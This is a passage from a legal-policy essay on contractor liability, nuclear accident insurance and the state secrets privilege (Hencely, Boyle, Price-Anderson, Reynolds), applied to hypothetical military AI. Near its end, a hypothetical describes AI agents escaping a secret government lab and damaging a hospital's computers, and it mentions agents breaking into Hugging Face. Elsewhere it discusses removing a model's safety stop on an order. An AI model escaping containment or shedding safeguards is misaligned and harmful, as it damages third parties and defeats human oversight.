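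This can help people find out what happened, because a company that claims it was following orders may now have to hand over its documents and answer questions under oath before an appeals court considers the claim. The process can still be slow. Menocal won this ruling more than eleven years after he sued, and there had been no trial.

### The April 2026 ruling

In *Hencely*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Fourth Circuit had stretched *Boyle* to cover the opposite situation. Sikorsky's defense in *Boyle* was that it had built what the government asked for. Hencely sued Fluor over conduct that the Army had not ordered or authorized, and had in some cases forbidden. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to lend Nayeb bomb-making tools or let him walk around the base alone. Hencely would probably have lost if he had objected only to the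 hiring of a former Taliban member, because the Army had approved that hiring.

Fluor and the Trump administration argued more broadly that the Constitution gives war powers to Congress and the president and so leaves no room for state tort suits over conduct in a war zone. Thomas cited old cases against this argument. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a neutral Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 1852 it upheld a judgment against an Army colonel who had seized an American merchant's goods in Mexico during the Mexican-American War. Thomas also noted that the Pentagon had told contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to shield them from responsibility for their own actions.

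The justices did not find Fluor liable. They assumed that it had acted without authorization and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit. Robert Wagman, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), thinks Fluor should now try to show that the Army expressly or tacitly approved Fluor's actions. The Army's refusal to pay for more supervision at workplaces could help Fluor show this, but it does much less to explain why nobody escorted Nayeb after his shift.

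### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the trial was very likely to become a judgment on the Army too. The Army had weighed the danger of letting former insurgents onto the base against its hopes for Afghanistan, and Alito thought a state's judges and juries should not review that decision. But Fluor has said it will blame the Army, and it has a strong financial reason to do so, because under South Carolina law it may have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault.

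Alito expected Fluor to demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. To keep the documents secret, the government might have to invoke the state secrets privilege, which can end a suit. He also worried that contractors in a war zone would weigh a commander's instructions against what a jury might say years later. The court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, since South Carolina courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Thomas thought this made no practical difference because both sides had relied on South Carolina law.

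Alito is probably right about the trial, because jurors can hardly decide how much of the blame belongs to Fluor without hearing that the Army knew about Nayeb's past and kept it from the company. But that is a weaker reason to dismiss the whole suit. The escort rules were military decisions too, and a contractor that ignored them can't easily object that a lawsuit interferes with the military's authority. The best reply is that the Army can enforce its own rules, and that a jury would be overriding its decision to keep Fluor on. But that would leave the decision about Fluor to the Army, which has its own reasons not to examine the attack too closely.

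Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Wagman told Bloomberg Law that the decision "does not change anything." Alex Sarria, another lawyer for contractors, called the new standard unworkable because the military asks contractors to help with nearly everything but does not always tell them how. Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026) predicts that more suits will reach discovery and advises contractors to keep careful records of the instructions they receive. Such records would also give investigators and injured people more to examine after a failure. Freshfields also notes that another April 2026 ruling, *Chevron v. Plaquemines Parish*, makes it easier for contractors to move such suits from state to federal court.

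### An AI model that injures a bystander

No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI model yet, so the answers in the following invented example are inferences from *Boyle* and *Hencely*. Suppose an AI model drives Army supply trucks between two bases in Virginia, and one truck hits a cyclist.

If the Army bought the same model that the developer sells to trucking companies, the cyclist can probably sue the developer, as in the example of the helicopter ordered by model number. The developer might answer that the Army tested and approved the model. But that doesn't show that an official considered the particular feature that caused the accident, and at least one appeals court has held that a rubber stamp is not enough. The cyclist would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the crash. If the Army had retrained the model after delivery, the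 developer could blame the Army's changes.

Now suppose the standard model stops the truck whenever it can't tell whether someone is in the road. The Army worries about ambushes and orders the developer in writing to remove this safeguard. The developer warns that this will make collisions more likely, but removes it. A suit against the developer over the missing safeguard would probably fail, because the developer meets all three of *Boyle*'s conditions. A suit against the government would probably fail too, because the Army made a policy choice about safety and military need. The cyclist could end up with no one to sue, even though the Army and the developer both knew about the danger.

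The wording of the order would matter. The draft contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" is closer to the air conditioner than to the escape hatch, because it specifies a result and leaves the developer to decide how to achieve it. A developer that achieved it by removing an unrelated safeguard would have a hard time showing that the government had ordered the removal.

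Finally, suppose that the developer removed the safeguard as ordered, but knew from its own tests that the model often missed cyclists at dusk. If it said nothing and the Army didn't know, the developer would lose its defense. It would be much safer legally if it had warned the Army, as Dario Amodei did when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. But *Boyle* covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, so a developer that never tested the model at dusk would have nothing to report. The rule therefore rewards honesty about test results but may also discourage testing. The cyclist would also need to obtain the developer's test results, which could be difficult if they were classified.

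*Boyle* may protect AI developers less often than it protects helicopter makers. An official can approve an engineer's drawing of an escape hatch, but a model's behavior comes largely from training, and nobody writes most of it down beforehand. When a model does something that neither the developer nor the government planned, it is hard to say that the government specified it.

Under *Hencely*, the location alone would not protect the developer if the same accident happened in a war zone. A targeting system raises a harder problem, because if an officer fires after reading a model's recommendation, the developer will say that the military's own decision caused the harm. Courts have protected weapons makers in wartime cases, including one over an airliner that an American warship shot down, but it is unclear how much of that protection survives.

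### Who can sue, and how Congress could stop them

*Hencely* helps soldiers most, because they can almost never sue the government. It does little for a contractor's own employees, since the Defense Base Act sends their claims to an administrative compensation system instead of the courts.

It is less clear whether foreign victims can sue. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit overturned a verdict ordering CACI, another contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over torture at Abu Ghraib prison. *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court had sharply narrowed the Alien Tort Statute, the law behind their case, two months earlier. Foreigners can still try to sue under ordinary tort law. *Hencely* may make that easier, because it undercut a 2009 ruling that had blocked such claims by other Abu Ghraib detainees.

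No one can bring such a suit unless a contractor departed from its instructions, or at least had some freedom in how to carry them out. If soldiers had been responsible for supervising Nayeb and had made the same mistakes, Hencely would have had no one to sue. A government that brings AI development in-house would remove this check without changing any law.

Congress could also remove it directly. Thomas acknowledged that the war zone "perhaps makes this a good case for Congress to intervene." The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options. Congress could protect contractors in combat even when they break their contracts, or only when they follow specific commands. It could also write the *Hencely* rule into law, or go further and deny contractors any protection based on the combat exception.

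Congress has restricted lawsuits against contractors before. In 1984 it required people who blamed contractors for injuries from atomic weapons tests to sue the government instead. An appeals court held in 1987 that the discretionary function exception barred their claims, so they could sue neither the contractors nor the government. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products, which could include AI security systems. If someone sues the seller of an approved product after a terrorist attack, the court presumes that the contractor defense applies unless the seller misled the department.

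The Pentagon could do part of this without Congress by giving contractors more precise written orders, which they could later cite in their defense. Contractors are also likely to ask for more money. David Panzer, a lawyer who represents them, told Bloomberg Law that they would have to build the new risk into their prices if nothing else covered it, and that they may want to negotiate for a promise that the government will pay any damages they owe.

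## Nuclear accident insurance: who pays and who inspects

A contractor that fears lawsuits can buy insurance or ask the government to promise to pay any damages. Injured people may get their money either way, but an insurer may inspect the contractor first and refuse to cover it. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 allows an unusually direct comparison of the two arrangements because it applies to both commercial reactors and the contractors that run federal nuclear weapons sites. Reactor owners must buy private insurance, while the government itself promises to pay claims against the weapons contractors.

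### How an insurer can act as a regulator

A company whose insurer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers lose money when this happens, so they try to counteract it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists their main methods. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss, and make cover depend on meeting a safety standard. After an accident, they can investigate and refuse to pay a customer that broke the terms. They can also refuse to sell a policy, which can shut a business down if the law requires it to have one.

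An insurer may also care about disasters that its customer has little reason to consider. A company worth $1 billion loses no more in a $200 billion accident than in a $2 billion one, because it can't pay more than it has. An insurer that has promised to pay much more than $1 billion has reason to worry about the difference.

### The nuclear insurance pool

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk, is the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States. One of its engineers, Seth Breitmaier, explained how it judges a site on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW. A large nearby population affects the premium, and an expensive data center next door can too, because an accident would do more damage. The engineers also check things like fire protection, groundwater monitoring and emergency plans. A plant that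 handles a natural hazard badly may get a worse engineering rating and a higher premium, or no policy.

American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections as independent of those done by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

The premiums are small. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A 20% surcharge would add $220,000, which is little for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year. The pool also puts about three quarters of each premium in a reserve and returns some of it after ten years, depending on the whole industry's losses. The pool has much more influence through its power to refuse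 cover than through its prices, because a large reactor needs the insurance to operate and its owner has no other pool to go to.

### One accident under both systems

Suppose an accident at a commercial reactor does $3 billion of damage to the public. The pool pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then split the remaining $2.5 billion equally, at about $26.3 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the maximum they could owe for one accident as about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so in this example the last of the money would arrive in the second year.

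If the same accident happened at a federal weapons site, the Energy Department would pay the full $3 billion.

| Cost | Commercial reactor | Federal weapons site |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million of public damage | Insurance pool | Energy Department |
| Next $2.5 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors | Energy Department |
| Public damage above the legal limit | Congress decides (limit about $16.3 billion) | Congress decides (limit $16.6 billion) |
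| Cleaning up the site | Owner, who must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance | Federal government |
| Breaking safety rules | Fine on the owner | Fine on the contractor, and perhaps a lower fee |

If a reactor failed, a company that owned only that reactor would pay less than 1% of the public's losses, the same share as the owner of any other single reactor, but it would also lose its reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the cleanup cost about $1 billion, while the insurance pool paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Sharing the cost also gives owners a reason to watch one another, and the industry set up its own inspection body within a year of the accident.

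In 1979, insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Families returned several thousand dollars. No American accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance, but the limits could still prove far too low. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the three-reactor Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

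### Why the pool stays out of weapons sites

The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) quotes the pool as saying it had "routinely declined" to insure the department's contractors. The pool cited the sites' history of lawsuits and troubled operations, their mix of civilian and military work, and contamination that nobody had fully mapped. A commercial plant with such a record might have had to close, but the weapons sites kept operating because the government's promise meant they didn't need the pool. Breitmaier gave a milder explanation in 2026, agreeing with his interviewer that the pool doesn't insure the contractors because the government already provides protection.

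The pool also does not cover new reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon authorizes. So a private developer that gets its approval from one of them instead of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also avoids the pool's inspections.

The Energy Department defends its system partly on cost. In 1998 the pool estimated that, if it covered the sites, it would offer at most $200 million of insurance for $500,000 to $2 million a year. Insuring 60 main contractors would have cost $30 million to $120 million a year and provided about 2% of the protection the government then offered. The department says it has since paid less in claims than it would have paid in premiums. This seems right. The two largest sums it reports since 1998 are a $375 million settlement with landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant and about $150 million for a small radioactive leak at the University of Washington.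 Together they come to about $525 million, while even the lowest premiums would have cost about $720 million over 24 years. But the comparison leaves out any accidents that the pool's inspectors might have prevented.

### Do insurers make companies safer?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's job. Insurers see many claims, so they learn what causes accidents, and they can change a price faster than an agency can change a rule. Unlike an agency, they also lose money if they misjudge a risk.

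Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often have little reason to make the effort. If one insurer pays to develop a good safety standard, its rivals can copy it. A customer who dislikes an inspector's demands can switch to a less strict insurer. Insurers that want to grow may also set prices too low. Some of the advice insurers give reduces lawsuits without reducing harm. For example, after a data breach, cyber insurers often bring in lawyers who discourage the customer from writing down what went wrong.

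Nuclear insurance should be a favorable case for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, because the pool has no competitors to copy it or take its customers. Yet there is little evidence that the insurance prevents accidents. Three Mile Island was insured when it melted down. The plants' record since then has been good, but two other bodies inspect the same plants, so nobody can tell how much the insurers contributed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, as well as on whether they meet the minimum rules. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that accidents became rarer. The pool also has a limited stake in catastrophes, because its site policy pays no more for a $15 billion accident than for a $500 million one.

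The uninsured weapons sites have a worse record than the pool's customers, but they also did different and often more dangerous work, much of it in secret, so comparing the two doesn't help much either.

Abraham and Schwarcz therefore seem closer to the truth about ordinary insurance markets. An insurer can be a strong regulator if the law requires coverage and no other insurer sells it, but then it resembles a private licensing agency.

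### Can fines do the insurer's job?

The Energy Department's indemnity covers a contractor even if it causes an accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. Congress saw the danger in this and in 1988 let the department fine indemnified contractors that break nuclear safety rules. The contractors' employees and directors can also face prosecution for knowing and willful violations. Fines have an advantage over lawsuits because the department can impose them before anyone gets hurt.

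Until 2005, though, the law exempted seven named organizations from paying fines. They included some of the most important contractors, such as the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. For nonprofit contractors, fines still can't exceed the fees they earn in a year.

The department can penalize a contractor more heavily by cutting its fee. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The government cut the fee of the consortium that then ran the laboratory by about $57 million, or 90%, which is far more than any surcharge the nuclear pool could impose. It later opened the contract to new bidders, but the University of California, a partner in the old consortium, was also part of the winning team.

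The Energy Department can use fines and fee cuts in place of an insurer's surcharge, and it has its own inspectors, but no outsider can refuse to insure the work. The department decides what work it wants done, writes the safety rules and pays the claims. Its enforcement office is separate from the offices that run the programs, which the department says helps to balance pressure over schedules and budgets. But all of these offices report to the same secretary, who may not want to stop work that the president considers urgent.

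### Promises to pay for hazardous defense work

Outside the nuclear weapons sites, the Pentagon mostly relies on Public Law 85-804. Since 1958, the law has let the military change contracts in ways that other laws would forbid, and officials use it to promise to cover contractors for "unusually hazardous" or nuclear risks, such as those of rocket launches. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), limits the government's payment to what the contractor's insurance does not cover, and the contractor still pays the deductible. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government's share does not grow. A private insurer can therefore still have money at risk, unlike at the weapons sites.

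A contractor loses protection for its own property and against most government claims if its senior managers acted in bad faith, but the promise still covers injured outsiders. This helps the victims, but it also gives the contractor less reason to fear their lawsuits. The government may also take control of the contractor's legal defense, and could then settle a case before the plaintiffs obtain many documents.

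The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in *Defense Contracting* (2024). Parts of the Pentagon reported about 348 requests for such promises from 2008 to 2022 under this law and a similar one for research contracts. They approved almost all the requests and had paid nothing. But nobody knows how much the government might owe, because the promises need no upper limit, the Pentagon keeps no central record of them, and Congress stopped requiring an annual report in 1998.

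At least 42 of the requests were classified, all of them made to the Navy. Navy officials told GAO that classified requests may skip the normal review. The Pentagon has a team of insurance specialists who can examine requests, but the Navy, which received about 281 of the 348, did not use it. Private insurers do study the contractors' risks in detail. According to GAO, before offering a policy they increasingly consider whether the government has promised to cover the worst losses. Without those promises, some might leave the market.

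The law does not define "unusually hazardous," so officials could probably apply the term to a military AI system. But the contract would have to define the risk, which would be hard for a model whose failures nobody can list in advance.

### What happened to the makers of Agent Orange

A contractor that gets no such promise can end up paying for the government's decisions. In the 1960s, the military bought Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed over Vietnam, from several chemical companies. The military specified the formula and used the Defense Production Act to compel the companies to produce it. Many veterans later blamed the herbicide for their illnesses. They could not sue the government over injuries from their service, so they sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Hercules, which paid about $19 million of that, and Wm. T. Thompson, which paid about $3 million,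 asked the government to reimburse them.

The Supreme Court ruled against the companies 6–2 in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Their contracts contained no promise to cover such claims, and the majority refused to infer one. Federal law generally forbids officials to promise unlimited sums that Congress has not approved. Public Law 85-804 offered a formal exception, and the majority thought officials who meant to make such a promise would have used it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies should have had a chance to prove an implied promise.

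Hercules and Thompson might have paid nothing if they had not settled, because courts later accepted the government contractor defense against veterans who had stayed out of the settlement. The government paid none of the settlement, though it later paid many veterans disability benefits. The lesson for an AI developer is to get any promise in writing before the work starts.

### When the state insures itself

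Most companies buy insurance because one big loss could ruin them. The US government can tax and borrow, so it generally pays for losses as they happen, which is called self-insurance. This saves it from paying for an insurer's overhead and profit, but no premium rises as a program becomes more dangerous. A manager whose premium doubled would have to find the money in that year's budget and might have to explain the increase. With self-insurance, nothing appears in the budget before an accident, and often nothing appears afterward either.

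The Judgment Fund, rather than the responsible agency, usually pays settlements and court judgments against the US government. The fund has no upper limit, and Congress doesn't have to vote on each payment. An agency normally pays injury settlements of up to $2,500 from its own budget, while the fund pays larger ones, so a minor accident can cost the agency more than a major one.

Congress already requires agencies to repay the fund for awards in contract disputes and, under a 2002 law, for awards in discrimination and whistleblower retaliation cases. It could do the same for injuries caused by AI. An agency might respond by testing more carefully, but it could also fight valid claims harder or ask Congress for a bigger budget.

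### What insurers are doing about AI

Private insurers have so far been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

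*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents still falls under ordinary policies that don't mention it or charge for it. Insurers who don't know they are covering a risk won't inspect it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

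AI is also difficult to insure. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time, but three model providers account for more than 80% of business use, so one defect could lead many customers to claim at once. Models also change too fast for past claims to be a good guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results to set prices instead. They think insurers who cooperate could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is trying to build this market, so the forecast may be optimistic.

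In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's began covering losses from AI tools that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a business that combines a safety standard, audits and insurance. The available cover still looks small for the largest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

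Ordinary liability policies also usually exclude war, so insurers may not need a special exclusion for military AI. It is less clear whether war exclusions cover cyberattacks by states. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia, New Jersey courts held that an older war exclusion did not bar a claim by the drug company Merck. Lloyd's now requires its cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. A hospital damaged by a government's AI agents could therefore be unable to collect from its insurer or sue the government.

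### Proposals to cover AI contractors

The AI-in-Gov Council, a partnership between George Mason University and government suppliers including Amazon Web Services, wants the government to protect AI contractors that act in good faith from bearing sole responsibility for failures beyond their reasonable control. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* calls for safeguards against negligence, fraud and willful misconduct. But it proposes that agencies review a contractor's plan for managing risks when they award the contract, after which "minimal ongoing surveillance should be needed." The nuclear pool, by contrast, keeps inspecting plants after it has agreed to insure them. Ongoing checks matter even more for AI, because a contractor may replace a model several times during one contract.

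Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover AI developers for disasters that no private insurer could pay for, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Because there is no history of such disasters, the government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests a scoring method that also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Honest answers earn the most in theory, but a few developers with billions of dollars at stake might agree on their answers beforehand.

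By 2025, Trout favored a specialized insurer for the few largest developers, ideally one they would own jointly. It would cover only catastrophes, and the law would require developers to join. This resembles the nuclear system, in which owners pay for one another's accidents and so have a reason to inspect one another. Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that insurers should work alongside regulators, and does not expect insurers to replace them.

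These ideas would be harder to apply to secret military work. An insurer could hire inspectors with security clearances, but the Pentagon would decide what they saw. A survey of experts would work even less well, because most would not know the program existed.

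## The Reynolds air crash case: suing the state over a secret accident

Insurers can't price a risk they aren't allowed to examine, and judges have similar trouble deciding a lawsuit about such a risk. The American rule for these lawsuits comes from a case over the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber. Three widows sued the government, and the Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal and formally recognized the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

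### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 took off from Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test equipment for Project Banshee, a secret attempt to build bombers that could reach distant targets without a pilot. Nine airmen and four civilian engineers were aboard. At 18,500 feet, one of its four engines lost power. The pilot meant to shut it down but first pressed the button for a different engine, and the failing one caught fire. As he opened the bomb bay doors, the plane went into a spin that pinned people to the floor. Four men parachuted to safety, and the plane broke up over a cattle farm near Waycross. The journalist Barry Siegel reconstructed the flight from Air Force records in an investigation reposted in *B-29 Articles in LA Times last week* (John H, 2004).

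The nine dead included three of the engineers. Albert Palya and Robert Reynolds worked for the electronics company RCA, and William Brauner worked for one of its subcontractors.

RCA complained first. Seven weeks after the crash, one of its executives wrote to the head of the Air Force that the engineers had received no emergency briefing and that the plane had a long history of trouble. He asked for safer planes and the official report on any crash, and hinted that his engineers might refuse to fly. In February 1949 a general replied that planes did not fly if their safety was in question, except in extreme emergencies, and that he could not provide the report. The Air Force depended on RCA's expertise, so the company had much more leverage than the widows, but it didn't get the report either.

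### The widows' suit

Phyllis Brauner and Elizabeth Palya sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act in June 1949, and Patricia Reynolds followed in September. Their husbands were civilians, so the Feres doctrine, which bars suits over injuries in military service, did not apply. Their lawyer, Charles Biddle, asked whether the government had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating or fires, and government lawyers answered "No." Biddle also asked for the accident report and the statements of the three surviving airmen.

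The Air Force first argued that airmen would be less candid with investigators if outsiders could read what they said. It did not yet say that these papers contained secrets. Judge William Kirkpatrick rejected the argument in June 1950 and ordered the government to hand the papers over. After that order, Thomas Finletter, the secretary of the Air Force, formally objected that disclosing the plane's mission, or information about "its operation or performance," would harm the public interest. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows' lawyer question the surviving airmen about anything that was not classified.

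Kirkpatrick asked whether, if a mail truck hit a taxi, a court would have to accept the attorney general's claim that evidence about the accident would endanger the country. The government's lawyer said the court would. Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to show the report to him alone. When it refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court upheld the judgment in December 1951.

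The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in *United States v. Reynolds* on March 9, 1953. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that the plane had been testing secret electronics, so there was a reasonable danger that the report mentioned them. Nothing suggested that the electronics had caused the crash, so he thought the widows might be able to prove their case by questioning the airmen instead. The majority ruled without reading the report.

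The case went back to the trial court, but the widows settled about two months later for $170,000. *Herring v. United States*, a brief the Department of Justice filed in 2006, says the widows had apparently questioned the survivors by then.

### How the privilege works

Only the government can claim the privilege or give it up. The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim it after personally considering the matter. The government can claim the privilege even in a suit between private parties, for example if an injured person sues an AI developer over its work for the military.

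The judge then asks whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. How closely the judge looks depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. Sworn statements from officials may be enough if the need is weak, but if it is strong, the judge should probe further and may read the documents in private. The judge should not insist on reading the documents, however, if the circumstances alone show the danger. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the strongest need cannot overcome the privilege.

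A successful claim removes the evidence from the case, and the suit continues with whatever is left. Later courts have dismissed entire suits in three situations:

1. The plaintiff can't prove the claim without the secret evidence.
2. The defendant needs secret evidence for a valid defense.
3. The secret is so central that any trial would risk exposing it.

The second situation can be especially hard on plaintiffs, who may lose a well-supported case because of evidence they will never see.

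In a criminal case, the government may have to drop the charges if it withholds evidence the defendant needs. Vinson declined to apply this principle to the widows' suit, because the government had not started the case and could be sued only on terms it had accepted.

### What the accident report contained

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died. In February 2000, while searching the internet for traces of him, she found a small business that sold old Air Force accident reports, which the Air Force had opened to the public in 1996. She paid $63 for 220 pages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, she wanted to learn about his secret work and was disappointed to find almost nothing about it in them.

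She learned that in May 1947 the Air Force had ordered changes to B-29s, including heat shields, to remove a "definite fire hazard" in the engines. Nobody had made the changes to this plane, and an official had signed an exception so that it could fly anyway. The investigators concluded that it had not been safe to fly. They could not be certain what caused the fire, but they suspected a broken exhaust part and thought the missing changes might have made the fire worse. Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade newsletter, reviewed the papers and found no obviously sensitive material. It noted that the investigators had also faulted the Air Force for not briefing the civilians on emergency procedures.

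The government's "No" to Biddle was therefore false, although the lawyers who gave it may not have known that. One of them later told Kirkpatrick that he hadn't known the purpose of the flight when he first resisted handing over the report. The Air Force already had the investigators' findings when it reassured RCA.

The report also shows a weakness in Vinson's solution. The surviving airmen could describe the fire, the wrong button and the missing briefing, but they might not have known which maintenance orders the ground staff had ignored. Biddle had little reason to ask about orders that the government said did not exist.

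### Deception or a fair claim?

In 2003 the three families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused in one sentence. They then sued the government for fraud upon the court, seeking more than $1 million, roughly the $55,000 they had lost by settling plus 50 years of interest. The government argued that even perjury by its witnesses would not have amounted to such a fraud, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

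A trial judge dismissed the suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Judge Ruggero Aldisert wrote for a panel that included Samuel Alito, who joined the Supreme Court a few months later. Because the families accused officials of lying under oath, they had to show that the sworn statements had no reasonable truthful reading. The two sides disagreed about the word "its" in Finletter's objection. The families said he meant the operation of the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. The judges thought he more naturally meant the plane, whose engine problems the report described at length. Biddle had also read "its" as the plane in his own brief to the Supreme Court, which badly hurt the families' argument.

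Other points favored the government. The report named the squadron and said that its projects needed planes that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet, details that might have helped a Soviet analyst who already had other information. The Justice Department also argued that officials had not planned to trick the Supreme Court into recognizing a privilege for military secrets, because only a few pages of their 1950s brief dealt with secrets. Most of it argued for a much broader power to withhold any document in the public interest.

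But releasing the report seems unlikely to have seriously hampered national security. The Air Force had flown reporters over Washington in a remote-controlled plane in January 1947, so its interest in pilotless bombers was already public. The Soviet Union had been flying its own copy of the B-29 since 1947. The Justice Department conceded in 2006 that it knew of no sign that the B-29's history of engine fires had been classified when the widows sued. The Air Force could have blacked out the squadron's name and the altitude in a few minutes.

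The appeals court was probably right that the families could not prove perjury. In the ruling, Aldisert expressly left open whether the report contained secrets. A sworn statement can mislead a judge even if it has a truthful reading. Kirkpatrick would probably have noticed the problem if he had been allowed to read the report. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in 2006.

### From Civil War spies to deportation flights

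The Supreme Court had ruled on a secret contract long before *Reynolds*, in *Totten v. United States* (1875). The estate of a man who said he had spied for President Lincoln sued for his unpaid wages. The Court held that nobody could sue over such a contract, because the suit itself would reveal it. In 2005 it applied the same rule to two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

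The government has claimed the privilege much more often since the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times counted five claims from 1953 to 1970 and 50 from 1970 to 1994. Other counts differ because many claims never appear in a published ruling. The privilege has protected, among other things, the inspection records of a government mail truck involved in an accident, which is close to the example Kirkpatrick had called "fantastic."

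The privilege can also protect contractors. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Their families sued the companies responsible for the ship's missile defenses, and the government ended the suit by claiming the privilege.

In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), secrecy hurt contractors as well as helping them. The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth plane, the A-12. It canceled the contract in 1991 because the companies were behind schedule, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the Navy had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, but they needed secret evidence to prove it. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to grant relief to either side, so the companies kept the money they had received but could not collect the additional $1.2 billion they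 wanted. They settled in 2014 by giving the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and credits. An AI developer in a secret program might likewise be unable to enforce the government's promise to share information about a danger.

Two rulings in March 2022 strengthened the privilege further. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of using an informant to spy on them because of their religion. A 1978 surveillance law requires judges to review certain secret evidence in private. The men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

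In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo detainee sought testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. The Supreme Court still blocked the testimony, reasoning that confirmation by the contractors could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services. In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the B-29 report as a warning against accepting government secrecy claims on trust.

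In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the privilege to withhold details of deportation flights from a federal judge who was trying to find out whether officials had disobeyed his orders. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a case closer to AI, in which the government defeated a suit accusing it of infringing a patent and copyrights on software for identifying objects. That case had ended by August 2026.

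### A lawsuit over a secret AI accident

Suppose a government laboratory secretly tests AI agents, and some of them escape and damage a hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The hospital sues for negligence, and the government claims the state secrets privilege over everything the laboratory holds. The widows in Reynolds at least had a partial substitute for the evidence the government withheld.

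| Evidence the hospital would lack | Why it matters | What the widows had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs and the agents' written reasoning | To show what the agents did and why | Surviving airmen |
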